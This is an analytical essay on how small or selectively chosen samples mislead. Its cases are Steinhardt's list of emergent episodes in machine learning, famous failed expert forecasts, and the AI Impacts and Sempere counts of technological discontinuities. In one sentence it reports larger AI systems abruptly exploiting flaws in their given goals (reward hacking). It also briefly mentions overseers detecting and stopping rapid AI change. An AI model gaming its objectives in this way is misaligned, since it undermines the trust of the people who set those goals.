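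### How volcanologists separate the two

Volcanologists have this problem even though they have far more data. Their catalogues contain many more eruptions from recent centuries than from earlier ones, but there is no good reason to think that eruptions have become that much more frequent. Many older eruptions are missing from the record because erosion removed their deposits, later eruptions buried them, or few people lived close enough to write anything down.

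Kiyosugi, Connor and colleagues (2015), in *How many explosive eruptions are missing from the geologic record?*, analysed 700 large explosive eruptions in Japan. They grouped the eruptions by size, measured how many the record contained per thousand years at different ages, and fitted curves to the decline. Small eruptions disappear from the record much faster than large ones. On the standard scale of eruption size, which runs from 0 to 8, they estimated that 89% of level 4 eruptions were missing at an age of 100,000 years, about 65% of level 5 eruptions at 200,000 years, and between 36% and 39% of level 7 eruptions at 500,000 years.

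The estimates assume that eruptions have always been as frequent as they are now, so they can't prove that assumption. The difference between large and small eruptions is better evidence. If volcanoes had become more active, large eruptions should have become more frequent along with small ones, unless something had changed only the small ones. *Has volcanic activity been increasing?* applies this reasoning to recent history. The recorded number of small eruptions has risen, but the number of large ones, which people notice even in remote regions, has stayed roughly constant for more than a century.

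The number of recorded examples also depends on how closely people look. Japan has 3.4% of the volcanoes in the global database that Kiyosugi and colleagues used, but 39% of the eruptions, because geologists have studied it more closely. Similarly, Steinhardt's list covers 2020 and 2021 more thoroughly than other years because he was working in the field at the time and reading its papers as they came out.

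### Smaller episodes, a shared cause and the choice of clock

The volcanologists' remedy is to count only events too large for anyone to overlook. Steinhardt's episodes differ greatly in size. Learning from data changed how people build AI, and deep networks then replaced the main methods in one area after another, but grokking was a finding about small networks and artificial puzzles. If researchers had made a finding that small in 1975, few people in 2022 would have known of it.

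If we keep only changes that transformed the methods of the whole field, learning from data and deep networks qualify, but the single gap of 20 years between them can't show a trend. Few-shot learning arguably qualifies too, since giving a model instructions and examples in a prompt has become an ordinary way to use one. Including it gives gaps of 20 and 5 years, but two gaps would come in shrinking order by chance half the time. A high threshold is also unfair to recent changes, because people need years to recognise a great one. That makes a fair threshold harder to set, but the small episodes from earlier decades are still missing.

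The episodes of 1995 and 2015 also share a cause. Cheaper storage made learning from data practical, and cheaper storage and faster processors made deep networks practical. These may be two stages of one long change, and few-shot learning, which needed very large models, could be a third. Laplace's test assumes independent events, so it gives too much weight to a series of related ones. Because of the shared cause, forecasters may do better to track the price and quantity of hardware, which anyone can measure, than the dates of four episodes.

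Whether the episodes show a trend can depend on which clock is used. Kvaløy and Lindqvist point out that a car's breakdowns form different patterns depending on whether its owner plots them by date, hours of use, mileage or the running cost of repairs. If greater scale brings about emergence, the natural clock is scale. Episodes might arrive at a steady rate for every tenfold increase in computing power and still speed up by the calendar, if the tenfold increases themselves come faster and faster.

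Measuring time in tenfold increases of computing power instead of years helps explain the pattern only if the growth rate of computing power changed. If computing power always grew tenfold every six years, a steady rate of episodes per tenfold increase would also be a steady rate per year. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power behind the largest systems grew tenfold every six years until 2010 and every two years after that. There would then have been ten tenfold increases from 1950 to 2010 and six more by January 2022, and Steinhardt's episodes would fall after 7.5, 12.5, 15 and 15.5 of them. Laplace's test on this scale gives a U of 2.0 and a p of about 0.02, compared with 0.005 by the calendar. A speed-up of that size would account for part of the pattern, and forgetting, chance or a real increase would have to explain the rest.

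Breakthroughs could also be measured against the number of people instead of the number of years. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* follows an earlier argument by its author that population growth could explain the faster pace of breakthroughs over the last two thousand years, even if the rate per billion people stayed the same. Machine learning has many more researchers than in 1990, so the same rate of discoveries per researcher would produce more discoveries each year.

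If emergence tracks either computing power or the number of researchers, it would still become more frequent by the calendar, and Steinhardt's claim would be true as stated. But the forecast would change, because the acceleration would last only as long as that quantity kept growing at an increasing pace. A curve fitted to the dates alone gives no reason to expect the frequency to level off.

### The examples he left out, and the bet

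Steinhardt knew that his list might be biased towards recent events, but he argued that his point would probably survive a more careful selection because he had left out several ambiguous examples. In one, AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, acquired many chess concepts at about 32,000 training steps. In another, larger systems abruptly began to exploit flaws in the goals they had been given, a failure known as reward hacking. In others, language models became able to do arithmetic or use supporting information as they grew, and a kind of training that harmed small models helped large ones. The last example was a researcher's anecdote that resembled grokking.

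This defence helps the existence claim, because it shows that he had more than four cases to choose from and that anyone who rejects one of the four can look at others. It does much less for the trend claim, because he took the extra examples from what he called recent papers, and those he dated come from 2020 and 2021. Adding them would make the acceleration look steeper, but a writer who remembered recent work well and older work poorly would have found the same examples. A useful correction would have been to search papers from the 1970s and 1980s for sudden improvements as minor as these. If the search found few, fading memory would become a much weaker explanation for the apparent acceleration.

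Steinhardt's offer to bet that there would be more phase transitions doesn't settle the matter either, because he could win without any acceleration. If a transition occurs every year and people forget most of them, he would win almost at once. To test the trend claim, the two sides would have to bet on a comparison between periods, using lists made equally soon after each period so that people have had the same time to forget. Someone could list the transitions of the previous five years in January 2022, and someone could do the same in January 2027 with equal effort and the same rule for what counts.

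Steinhardt's list has two episodes from the five years before January 2022. A list for the next five years would need at least nine to show a significant increase in the rate, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The power-law model, using its central estimate of a steep acceleration, predicts about two. So even if emergence were speeding up as his dates suggest, five more years of equally careful counting would probably not reveal it. A test with a real chance of detecting the acceleration would have to count smaller and more numerous events.

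## Famous failed forecasts and the problem of chosen examples

Another well-known argument from a few examples concerns expert predictions about new technology. The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warn against relying on scientists who confidently call a technology impossible or many decades away. Ord's book *The Precipice* and Yudkowsky's earlier essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* support this warning with the same few stories.

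In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine". According to Ord, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. In 1939 Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and about three years later he was running one in Chicago. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that nobody would fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. Yudkowsky also used the development of nuclear engineering as a whole as an example, since most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.

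### The stories up close

In *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020), Michael Aird largely agreed with Ord and Yudkowsky's conclusion but thought the stories supported it less clearly than the two writers implied. Much of his material came from Ord's footnotes.

According to one footnote, when Fermi was asked what he meant by "remote possibility", he said ten percent. The physicist Isidor Rabi, who was there, objected that ten percent is not remote if it is your chance of dying. Yudkowsky reports the same estimate as 90% confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. But things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so Fermi may have judged the evidence well and only been wrong to call the possibility "remote".

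The story's strength as evidence depends heavily on the number. Suppose we suspect that the things physicists call improbable really happen half the time. If Fermi meant 10%, the chain reaction was five times as likely if our suspicion is right as if his estimates were accurate. If he had meant one in a thousand, it would have been 500 times as likely. A commenter on Aird's post thought the number was a distraction, because only a few years before he built the reactor, Fermi evidently lacked most of the information he needed. That is a fair point about how hard forecasting is, but experts can still attach sensible probabilities to hard forecasts.

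The Wright story comes from a speech Wilbur Wright gave to a French flying club in 1908. Aird suggested that Wright might have invented the remark to make his achievement sound more impressive, misremembered it after seven years, or spoken in frustration without meaning it as a forecast. Even if he did mean it, a single private remark from years of work is weak evidence about the forecasts that experts publish. Ord also mentioned a "staggering" list of eminent scientists who had denied that flight was possible or near. Aird looked up the first and last quotations on a similar list that Yudkowsky had cited, and could confirm only the first.

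Rutherford's pessimistic forecast helped cause its own failure by annoying Szilard into looking for a way to prove him wrong. Aird thought this made the failure less surprising. A commenter replied that it made matters worse, because if experts' denials regularly provoked people like this, experts would be least reliable about the dangers they denied most firmly. Aird partly agreed but doubted that forecasts generally backfire. Ord adds in a footnote that people dispute the timing of Szilard's discovery, and that Rutherford may have been hiding what he saw as a potential weapon. If he was, the public still couldn't trust what he said, but the reason would be secrecy rather than poor judgement.

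Secrecy also explains much of the surprise at Hiroshima. Harry Truman learned about the American bomb project only when he became president. But the British, Germans and Soviets had their own nuclear weapons programmes, so the bomb surprised somewhat fewer people than Yudkowsky's account suggests. Aird doubted that a secret wartime project was a good guide to AI, which companies were developing fairly openly in 2020. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on a study of sudden technological advances, replied that what matters is how open the companies will be when the most dramatic advances come.

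### How the writers found their stories

Aird's main argument holds even if all four forecasts clearly failed. Four cases are a very small sample, but he thought the way Ord and Yudkowsky chose them mattered more than their number. They might have searched for failures, already known some from earlier searches, or remembered many forecasts and mentioned the ones that suited their point. Any of these methods would produce a list of only failures, whatever share of all forecasts had failed. People rarely write about denials that turn out to be right, such as physicists' long-standing claim that nobody can build a perpetual-motion machine, because they make poor stories.

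In a footnote, Aird described the evidence as people looking for failures and being able to find four. He wrote that this is almost as likely if experts are right 99% of the time as if they are right 1% of the time. He gave no calculation, but the table gives the probability of ending up with four failures by different methods. It assumes that each forecast has the same chance of failing, independently of the others, and that a searcher finds every failure in the pool.

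| How someone gets four failures | If 1% of forecasts fail | If 20% fail | If 99% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws four forecasts at random, and all are failures | 0.00000001 | 0.0016 | 0.96 |
| Searches 100 forecasts and finds at least four | 0.018 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| Searches 1,000 forecasts and finds at least four | 0.99 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

If 1% of forecasts fail, a pool of 1,000 will contain about ten failures, so someone looking for four will nearly always find them. They would also find four if 99% failed, so the likelihood ratio between failure rates of 99% and 1% is about 1, and finding four failures should barely change a person's odds. If the same four had been drawn at random, the ratio would be close to 100 million.

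In a pool of only 100 forecasts, the searcher's four failures count against the 1% failure rate by a factor of about 54, because a pool with that rate would usually contain only one or two failures. Chosen examples can therefore be evidence against very low failure rates, but they don't help distinguish between higher ones. A searcher is practically certain to find four failures in a pool of 100 whether 20% of forecasts fail or 99% do. If four forecasts were instead drawn at random and all failed, that would favour 99% over 20% by a factor of about 600.

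The size of the pool therefore matters a great deal, and it depends on how many forecasts the searcher could have come across. Someone who recalls examples may be choosing from a hundred forecasts. But a writer who borrows famous stories relies on the searches of everyone who passed them on, and the combined pool could easily run to thousands.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell also used the Fermi story. If several people had searched independently and found the same few cases, that would suggest there were few good ones. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, from how often they catch the same animals twice. Aird raised the possibility that clear failures are scarce, but he thought it more likely that the writers had influenced one another. In that case their lists are not independent, and the repetition is not evidence of how many failures exist.

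Aird concluded that the stories should greatly change the views only of people who start out thinking that experts are almost certainly right, though he added that many people may think so. One well-documented failure is enough to change their views, because they deny only that such failures happen. Ord concluded only that the record of eminent scientists isn't good enough to bet our lives on. If a mistake could be fatal, a failure rate of a few percent would justify that caution. The stories are much weaker support for the idea that experts usually get such things wrong.

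The bottom row of the table applies to Steinhardt's episodes too, if machine learning has offered a thousand chances for emergence.

### What chosen examples can still show

Several readers defended the use of small or selected samples. One borrowed an example from Douglas Hubbard's *How to Measure Anything*. Someone who has no idea how heavy a gram is can learn roughly how many grams a jelly baby weighs by weighing one from the packet. Similarly, under the rule of succession, starting from a flat prior, the first matching case moves the estimate much further than the fourth.

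Aird agreed, but replied that representativeness mattered more here than sample size. The reader's sweet came out of the packet at random, and even choosing the heaviest jelly baby would do little harm, because they all weigh about the same. But some expert forecasts succeed and others fail, so picking only failures determines the result in advance.

Kokotajlo argued that even cherry-picked cases can be useful if they come from a small enough set. Suppose there have been only 100 important technological advances, including nuclear weapons and aeroplanes. If those two surprised almost the whole world, then at least 2% of important advances did. This minimum holds even if someone chose the two because they were surprising, since examining the other 98 could only add to the count. He thought the two might even belong in the top 20, which would raise the minimum to 10%.

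This argument is sound, but the minimum depends on the length of the list. Someone who shortens it from 100 to 20 while thinking of bombs and aeroplanes raises the minimum fivefold without learning anything. We therefore have to choose the technologies for their importance, regardless of how surprising they were. To apply the 2% to the next important advance, we must also assume that it is exchangeable with the earlier ones. Aird accepted the argument but pointed out that it concerns only the most important technologies, whereas Ord and Yudkowsky sometimes seemed to be writing about forecasts in general.

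Steinhardt's episodes set a minimum for the share of cases that show emergence, but its size depends on what counts as a case. If machine learning has gone through twenty comparable increases in scale, and four brought emergence, then the share is at least 20%, regardless of how he chose them. If each combination of a model and a task is a separate case, there are many thousands, and four examples set a minimum close to zero.

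Another commenter argued that Aird's criticism was also open to the charge of selection. A critic who examines failures one by one has many possible reasons to dismiss each: the forecast was private, vague or insincere, or it changed the outcome. The commenter doubted that these examples were any more flawed than the average expert prediction of the twentieth century, and Aird called this a good point. A critic who tests failures for such flaws should test successes in the same way. Suppose that 20 of 100 forecasts fail, and that half of the failures and half of the successes are too unclear to count. Removing only the unclear failures leaves 10 failures in 90 forecasts, so the failure rate seems to fall from 20% to 11%. Removing the unclear successes as well leaves 10 failures in 50 forecasts, and the rate is still 20%.

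### Older warnings from psychology and political science

Even a fair sample of four would tempt people to conclude too much. By the law of large numbers, very large random samples closely resemble the population they come from. Tversky and Kahneman (1971), in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, argued that people, including trained scientists, wrongly expect the same of small samples.

They asked 84 people at psychology meetings to imagine that an experiment on 20 subjects had given a significant result (z = 2.23), and to estimate the probability that another 10 subjects, analysed separately, would also give a significant result on a one-tailed test. The median answer was 85%. A reasonable answer is about 48%, and only nine people answered between 40% and 60%. If the true effect is exactly as large as it looked in the original experiment, halving the number of subjects reduces the expected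 z to 2.23 × √(10/20), or 1.58. A significant result requires 1.645, so the repeat would fail slightly more often than it succeeded.

The Michigan students who read about the Barratos did trust larger samples more when a property seemed to vary, so people can take sample size into account. But Tversky and Kahneman's respondents, who worked with data professionally, still badly underestimated how much small samples differ from one another. The two psychologists listed "undue confidence in early trends" among the habits that follow from this mistake, and a trend based on four dates is a very early one.

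They were writing about random samples, whereas the political scientist Barbara Geddes wrote about samples that researchers choose by their outcome. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) described research into why some developing countries grew so quickly. Scholars often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five, the government had tightly controlled workers and unions during the years of fastest growth, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helped economies grow.

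Geddes checked this against a much larger set of developing countries, leaving out some groups, such as communist states and rich oil exporters. She scored each country's treatment of labour from 1, for free unions and regular legal strikes, to 4, for banned or wholly controlled unions, no real right to strike, or severe violence against workers. She then compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Differences in repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly, if anything. She cautioned that such a simple comparison couldn't refute the theory, because other influences on growth might be hiding a real effect. But the larger set showed that slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often as fast-growing ones, which couldn't be seen by studying only the five successes.

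Researchers can also select by outcome without meaning to. When Geddes looked only at East Asian countries, repression seemed to account for 56% of the variation in growth. A specialist might study these countries because he knows the region. But they grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region meant choosing fast growers. Someone who takes examples of emergence from published papers may do something similar if researchers are more likely to write up a sudden leap than a steady improvement.

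In another test, Geddes started with a supposed cause and checked whether the outcome followed. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and argued that foreign military threats helped to cause them. Geddes took nine Latin American countries that seemed to have the social conditions Skocpol's theory required, and found eight wars in which they had suffered invasion or lost territory. Only Bolivia's defeat in 1935 led to a revolution within twenty years. The countries were not a random sample and defeat is a crude measure of threat, so the test was not decisive. Still, a foreign threat can precede every famous revolution even if most threats do not lead to revolution. Steinhardt, like Skocpol, worked back from the outcome to the supposed cause.

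Geddes wanted researchers to keep using chosen cases, which she thought were ideal for working out in detail how something happens and for suggesting causes that others can test. Steinhardt's account of cheaper storage is useful in this way.

### Making a short list more informative

A writer with only a few examples can at least explain how he found them. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post about weaknesses in Yudkowsky's forecasting record, admits that its writer "picked out the examples that immediately came to mind". Readers who know this can allow for it. A better method would be to set the selection rule before looking, for example by taking every confident denial in one scientific society's annual addresses between 1900 and 1950. If four of those denials turned out to be wrong, readers would also know how many there were in total.

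A chapter on failed denials should also mention some denials that held up, and a list of emergent changes should include increases in scale that looked promising but brought only steady improvement.

The most effective remedy is to let someone else choose the cases, preferably before anyone knows how they will turn out. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, assessed a list of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. Because the list was written before the outcomes were known, the assessors could not fill it with failures or successes. They concluded that Kahn and Wiener had probably been overconfident, expecting too much of technology, which is the opposite of Rutherford's mistake. A writer who wanted to show that experts promise too much could therefore find plenty of examples too.

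Kokotajlo suggested checking how much experts were surprised by technologies that he and his colleagues had already collected as examples of sharp breaks from earlier trends. He admitted that such breaks may surprise experts more than ordinary progress does, so the collection isn't a random sample. But they hadn't chosen any technology on the grounds that a famous scientist once said it was impossible.

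## Counting the technologies that did not jump

The collection Kokotajlo had in mind was AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). Researchers at AI Impacts, a project that looks for evidence about how AI will develop, added to the collection until 2020. They also recorded the trends in which they looked for a jump and found none, so they could calculate the rate of jumps. Later in 2020, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to get a fairer rate by taking his technologies from a list that other people had compiled for another purpose.

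Both efforts counted *discontinuities*, meaning progress that arrives many years earlier than the previous trend implied. A discontinuity need not involve emergence, since a ship can be decades ahead of the trend in size and still be only a bigger ship. Emergence can also happen without a discontinuity, as when ice melts on schedule in a steadily warming room. These rates therefore bear on Steinhardt's claim only by analogy. But both efforts had to settle what counts as a case and how many cases failed, which Steinhardt left open.

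### Progress measured in years

The AI Impacts researchers first chose something measurable, such as the pounds of cotton that one worker could clean of seeds in a day, and looked for historical records of it. For each new record they worked out how many years of progress it represented at the earlier rate, and subtracted the years that had actually passed:

$$D = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{last}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}})$$

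Here y is the level of the metric, t is the date and r is the earlier rate of progress per year. In the project's worked example, a metric stands at 600 units and has been growing by two units a year. Five years later an invention takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity, D, is 95 years. If the metric had been growing by 20 units a year, the same rise would have been a discontinuity of five years. If a metric stands still for a century and then jumps to the level it would have reached at the old rate, D is zero.

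The researchers ignored discontinuities of less than ten years and called those of 100 years or more *large*. Old records are often sparse or erratic, so a new point can lie far from the trend line without being surprising. A researcher therefore judged each discontinuity and called it *robust* only if it clearly departed from a well-established trend. The printing press did not qualify, because the project had figures for book production only every fifty or hundred years, and the jump after the invention of printing was not much larger than others in nearby centuries.

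The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier points. The researchers usually assumed a straight line or steady percentage growth. By that standard the *SS Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s that seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was around 400 years early. But the warships they compared it with had been following a steeper curve, which reaches infinity in the late 1860s, and against that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. Sempere had the same problem in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an earlier set of case studies. A record-breaking flight round the world in 1931 was 11 years early if he measured travel time in days, and 40.5 years early if he used the logarithm of travel time.

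### Ten events in 38 trends

AI Impacts investigated 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis.

| Kind of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one | Share of the 38 trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of ten years or more | 88 | 20 | 53% |
| Robust | 20 | 16 | 42% |
| Large | 39 | 15 | 39% |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 | 32% |

Ten events produced all 14 of the large robust discontinuities described in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020): the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun (German artillery of the First World War), nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

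The 38 trends are not all independent. The researchers followed several measures of the tallest structures, three of which coincide in ancient times, so one pyramid accounts for three of the 12 trends in the bottom row. One ship accounts for two more. Counting by area instead of by trend gives nine out of 21, or 43%.

The average trend had about 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year, or one every thousand years. The project also pooled the years of all its trends and got about 0.0002 discontinuities a year. This rate is much lower partly because some trends include thousands of poorly recorded years.

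Some of the ten events look much like emergence. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further every year after 1903, but until 1919 none could cross the Atlantic without stopping, so their speed didn't count towards the record for crossing it. When their range reached about 1,600 miles, the record reflected more than a decade of gradual improvement in speed all at once, and the crossing became about four times as fast. Grace estimated that if the Wrights' first aeroplane had been able to cross in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. She thought someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the similar jump in 1957, when a missile first had the range to cross an ocean.

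### Why 32% is an upper bound

The researchers started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they asked on Facebook and Quora, took tips from friends and readers, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported that they also offered payments of $50 to $500 for strong historical examples. From these suggestions, they picked trends that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data.

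For this reason they call their figures a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The true share depends on the trends they didn't examine. Suppose there are 1,000 comparable trends, including the 38 they examined. If none of the other 962 contains a large robust discontinuity, the true share is 12 in 1,000, or about 1%. If the others jump as often as the chosen ones, it is 32%. The true share could also be higher than 32%, because the researchers followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps. Kokotajlo's argument about the 100 most important technologies, by contrast, gave a minimum.

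The longer search changed Grace's mind about how rare large discontinuities are. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts had judged that discontinuities of more than about ten years "seem to be rare". Grace later wrote that large ones were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, which is a sound inference only if the search would probably have found them. But later suggestions were better, and the team found many discontinuities in places where it wasn't particularly looking for them.

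Her data also provide some evidence against the claim that growing knowledge and investment have made sudden breaks steadily more common across technology. Most of the discontinuities came after 1800, which may reflect better records, but she saw no obvious increase since then. Seven of the nine robust discontinuous events since 1900 had happened by 1960, and one would expect more than two to have come later if such breaks were becoming steadily more common. Nine events are too few to show a slowdown, however, and the researchers didn't search every decade equally hard.

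### Image labelling and chess

Two of the 38 trends concern AI, and one of them includes AlexNet. ImageNet was an annual contest to label photographs, and in its first two years, 2010 and 2011, every team got at least 25% of the images wrong. In 2012 AlexNet got 16.4% wrong, while every other team still got at least 25% wrong. Yet AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the discontinuity at only three years. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% is probably harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%, so the researchers also measured the discontinuity using the logarithm of the error rate, which gave four years, and its reciprocal, which gave six.

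These figures rest on a trend with two points. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives the best error rate in 2010 as 28.2%. If the best error rate in 2011 had been 27.3%, the earlier rate of progress would have been 0.9 percentage points a year, and the same calculation would have put AlexNet 11 years ahead of the trend. A different result from one team in 2011 could therefore have changed whether AlexNet counted as a jump.

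The chess record is much longer. A Swedish association rates programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the best program's rating from 1984 to 2018. The rating rose in nearly a straight line, with no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The most noticeable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress, partly because the association introduced faster computers at the same time as a strong new program.

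Together the two trends cover about 36 years. At a rate of 0.001 a year, which is an upper bound, the chance of finding a large robust discontinuity in that time would be only about 4%. One would therefore expect to find none whether or not AI is unusual. Grace herself noted that two trends isn't very many.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them hard to see in a fast-moving field. One reader of Sempere's later count imagined a secret project that spent about a trillion dollars on a single AI system when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. That is a ten-thousandfold increase, but AI developers had been increasing their use of computing power so quickly that the reader put the jump at slightly under four years, too small to count as even moderate.

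We also can't tell from these measurements whether the field changed in kind. Steinhardt's second episode was a change of method, from hand-designed features to learned ones, and an error rate doesn't show which method produced it. Researchers can abandon most of a field's methods while its best score moves only a few years ahead of schedule, and something like that happened after AlexNet. In chess, computers became better than the best human players in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. This happened in the middle of the smooth period, so if we count it as a qualitative change, steady growth was enough to bring it about.

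The kind of metric may matter too. The researchers called some metrics "features", meaning things that are good to have but aren't the main goal, such as the size of a ship. The 16 features of products averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, against 0.7 for the other 22 metrics. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its holds, and the Paris Gun, which could fire a shell 25 miles into the air when the earlier record was about one mile, was a poor weapon. People can make a sudden large gain on a measure that nobody has been trying hard to improve. Contest entrants were working hard to reduce image-labelling errors, and chess programmers to win, so smooth progress on those measures is less surprising than it would be elsewhere.

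### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

Grace ended her summary with a list of open questions, including what a more random sample of trends would look like. Sempere had already noticed this sampling problem in his own case studies. Someone had pointed him to the *Great Eastern* because it was surprising, so he could learn little from it about base rates. He thought it might be better to work through Wikipedia's lists of the branches of engineering and science.

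His later count comes very close to that. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of articles on the history of technology, whose editors probably weren't thinking about discontinuities. For most of them he read the Wikipedia entry and used his judgement, without requiring numerical data. He concluded that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the 32 definite or possible ones "big", including aviation, nuclear weapons, printing, aluminium production, radar and PCR, a method of copying DNA. Those that probably hadn't jumped included ceramics, hearing aids, roller coasters and bladed weapons. They also included perpetual motion machines, though leaving these out would hardly change the result.

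The top of his range was 24%, or 12 out of 50. For the bottom, he supposed that a careful investigation would find only a third of his 12 big cases to be large and robust, in line with AI Impacts' 32%. That would leave four, or 8%. He thought this was too strict, because requiring robustness would exclude real jumps that left poor records, and he was astonished that printing didn't qualify.

Sempere listed several weaknesses. Wikipedia's editors may favour technologies that come easily to mind or that matter to English speakers. Someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them, and he suggested diluting this bias by pooling several people's judgements. He didn't mention that the cases also overlap. He gave the replacement of vacuum tubes by transistors as one of the jumps in radio and also listed the transistor as a big case of its own. Rockets and spaceflight, too, share much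 of their history.

### Sampling error and the choice of definition

Suppose the 50 technologies were a random sample and Sempere had classified each correctly. Starting from a flat prior, 12 successes and 38 failures give Beta(13, 39), which puts 95% of its probability between about 14% and 37%. The same calculation for other definitions gives very different ranges:

| What counts as a success | Number out of 50 | Share | 95% interval |
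|---|---|---|---|
| Any discontinuity, including possible ones | 32 | 64% | 50% to 76% |
| Any discontinuity he was fairly sure of | 19 | 38% | 26% to 52% |
| A big one | 12 | 24% | 14% to 37% |
| A large robust one (his guess) | 4 | 8% | 3% to 19% |

Even without the top row, changing the definition moves the answer from 8% to 38%, a wider range than the uncertainty from having only 50 cases. More cases would reduce only the sampling error. If Sempere had examined 200 technologies and found 48 big discontinuities, the interval would shrink to about 19% to 30%, but if two people disagreed about the meaning of "big", their estimates would differ as much as before.

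The yearly rate depends just as much on choices about which technologies to count and when to start the clock. Sempere first measured how long each technology had existed before its first big discontinuity. The average was 1,055 years, which suggests a rate of about 0.1% a year, close to the AI Impacts figure. But people had been trying to fly, for instance, for a very long time before they succeeded. So he left out printing and started the clock in 1750, or when the technology began if that was later. The average fell to 88 years, which suggests roughly 1% a year. Both averages leave out technologies that never jumped, so they apply only to those that will jump at some point. He combined the 1% a year with a chance of about 10% that a technology ever has a large robust discontinuity, and arrived at 0.1% a year for a technology about which he knew nothing else.

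### What his readers disputed

A member of the AI Impacts team pointed out that the two counts cover different stages of one process. People suggest technologies, the team briefly reviews the suggestions and keeps the promising ones, and then it collects data and measures. The 32% is the share of promising candidates that turned out to have large robust discontinuities. Sempere's 24% is roughly the share of all technologies that become promising candidates. Multiplying the two, as Sempere had done, therefore makes sense if his big cases are as promising as the team's candidates.

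The team member then found that AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's technologies, seven of which he had called big. Three of the eight had discontinuities, all large and robust. Three out of seven is about 43%, which would raise his estimate from 8% to about 10%. Sempere replied that eight cases were too few to worry about the difference. If the true rate were 32%, three discontinuities in eight would be almost as likely as two.

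The same person had a more serious doubt about what counts as one technology. Sempere's list includes both whole fields, such as "robotics", and single products, such as "condoms". A field that contains dozens of technologies has dozens of chances to jump, so a high share of jumps among fields is compatible with a very low rate for any one technology. Sempere tested this by dividing his list into broad and narrow entries, and found big discontinuities equally common in both, at 24%. He suggested that broad fields might have more places where a jump can happen, but that each jump would move the whole field less. But the test is weak. His percentages imply only 21 broad entries, five of them with big discontinuities, which is compatible with any rate from about 11% to 45%. The doubt matters for Steinhardt's argument because machine learning is a very broad entry. Something in it will nearly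 always be jumping, which tells us little about any particular ability.

Another reader thought the distinction nearly useless because, with enough hindsight, archives and variables, people can make almost anything look continuous. The number of coronavirus cases followed a smooth curve, but the pandemic took most people by surprise. The reader suggested asking whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and for the way they made decisions, and gave the example of how large ships appeared to the Aztecs. Sempere answered that he hadn't explained jumps away like this. He had counted radar as a big discontinuity even though engineers improved it in many small steps, because the steps came so quickly during the war. He added that if he had dismissed real jumps, his 24% would be too low.

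That is a good defence of the number, but it doesn't answer the question of whose surprise matters. *continuity assumptions*, an essay on AI safety, argues that when change is gradual, overseers can notice some critical measure starting to rise more steeply and then slow down or stop, which they can't do if the change comes in one leap. But a smooth curve helps only people who are watching it and know what it means, not those who first hear of a technology when it arrives.

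Sempere later posted his list again in a discussion of AI forecasts, and a reader reviewed each of the 12 big discontinuities. The reader accepted several, including nuclear weapons and printing, but doubted four. The growth of the petroleum industry might show only that people adopted a better fuel. Radar improved because governments put enormous effort into it. Radio looked like a series of fast but frequent innovations. The type of transistor Sempere meant was at first slower and less reliable than its rival. Another reader added that computing power per dollar grew at practically the same rate before and after that transistor's invention in 1959. Without these four, the share of big discontinuities falls from 24% to 16%.

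The first of these two readers still found 24% reasonable as the chance of a big discontinuity at some point in a field's history. But the discussion was about the moment when AI systems first reach roughly human-level intelligence, and the reader thought that even a 5% chance of a discontinuity then could be compatible with the 24% figure. This objection applies less to Steinhardt, who predicted more qualitative changes without saying when they would come, but anyone who uses his argument to forecast the next generation of systems has to answer it.

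### From 10% to 30%

Sempere wanted a prior for AI. He started with a chance of about 10% that a technology has a large robust discontinuity at some point, then raised it to about 30% for AI. He also doubled the yearly rate, from 1% to 2%, for the case where AI does jump. In support, he mentioned that GPT-3 was perhaps a discontinuity for language models, which several readers disputed. He wrote that he was "not doing this in a principled way" but drawing on his experience as a forecaster, and that more thought might change the estimate substantially.

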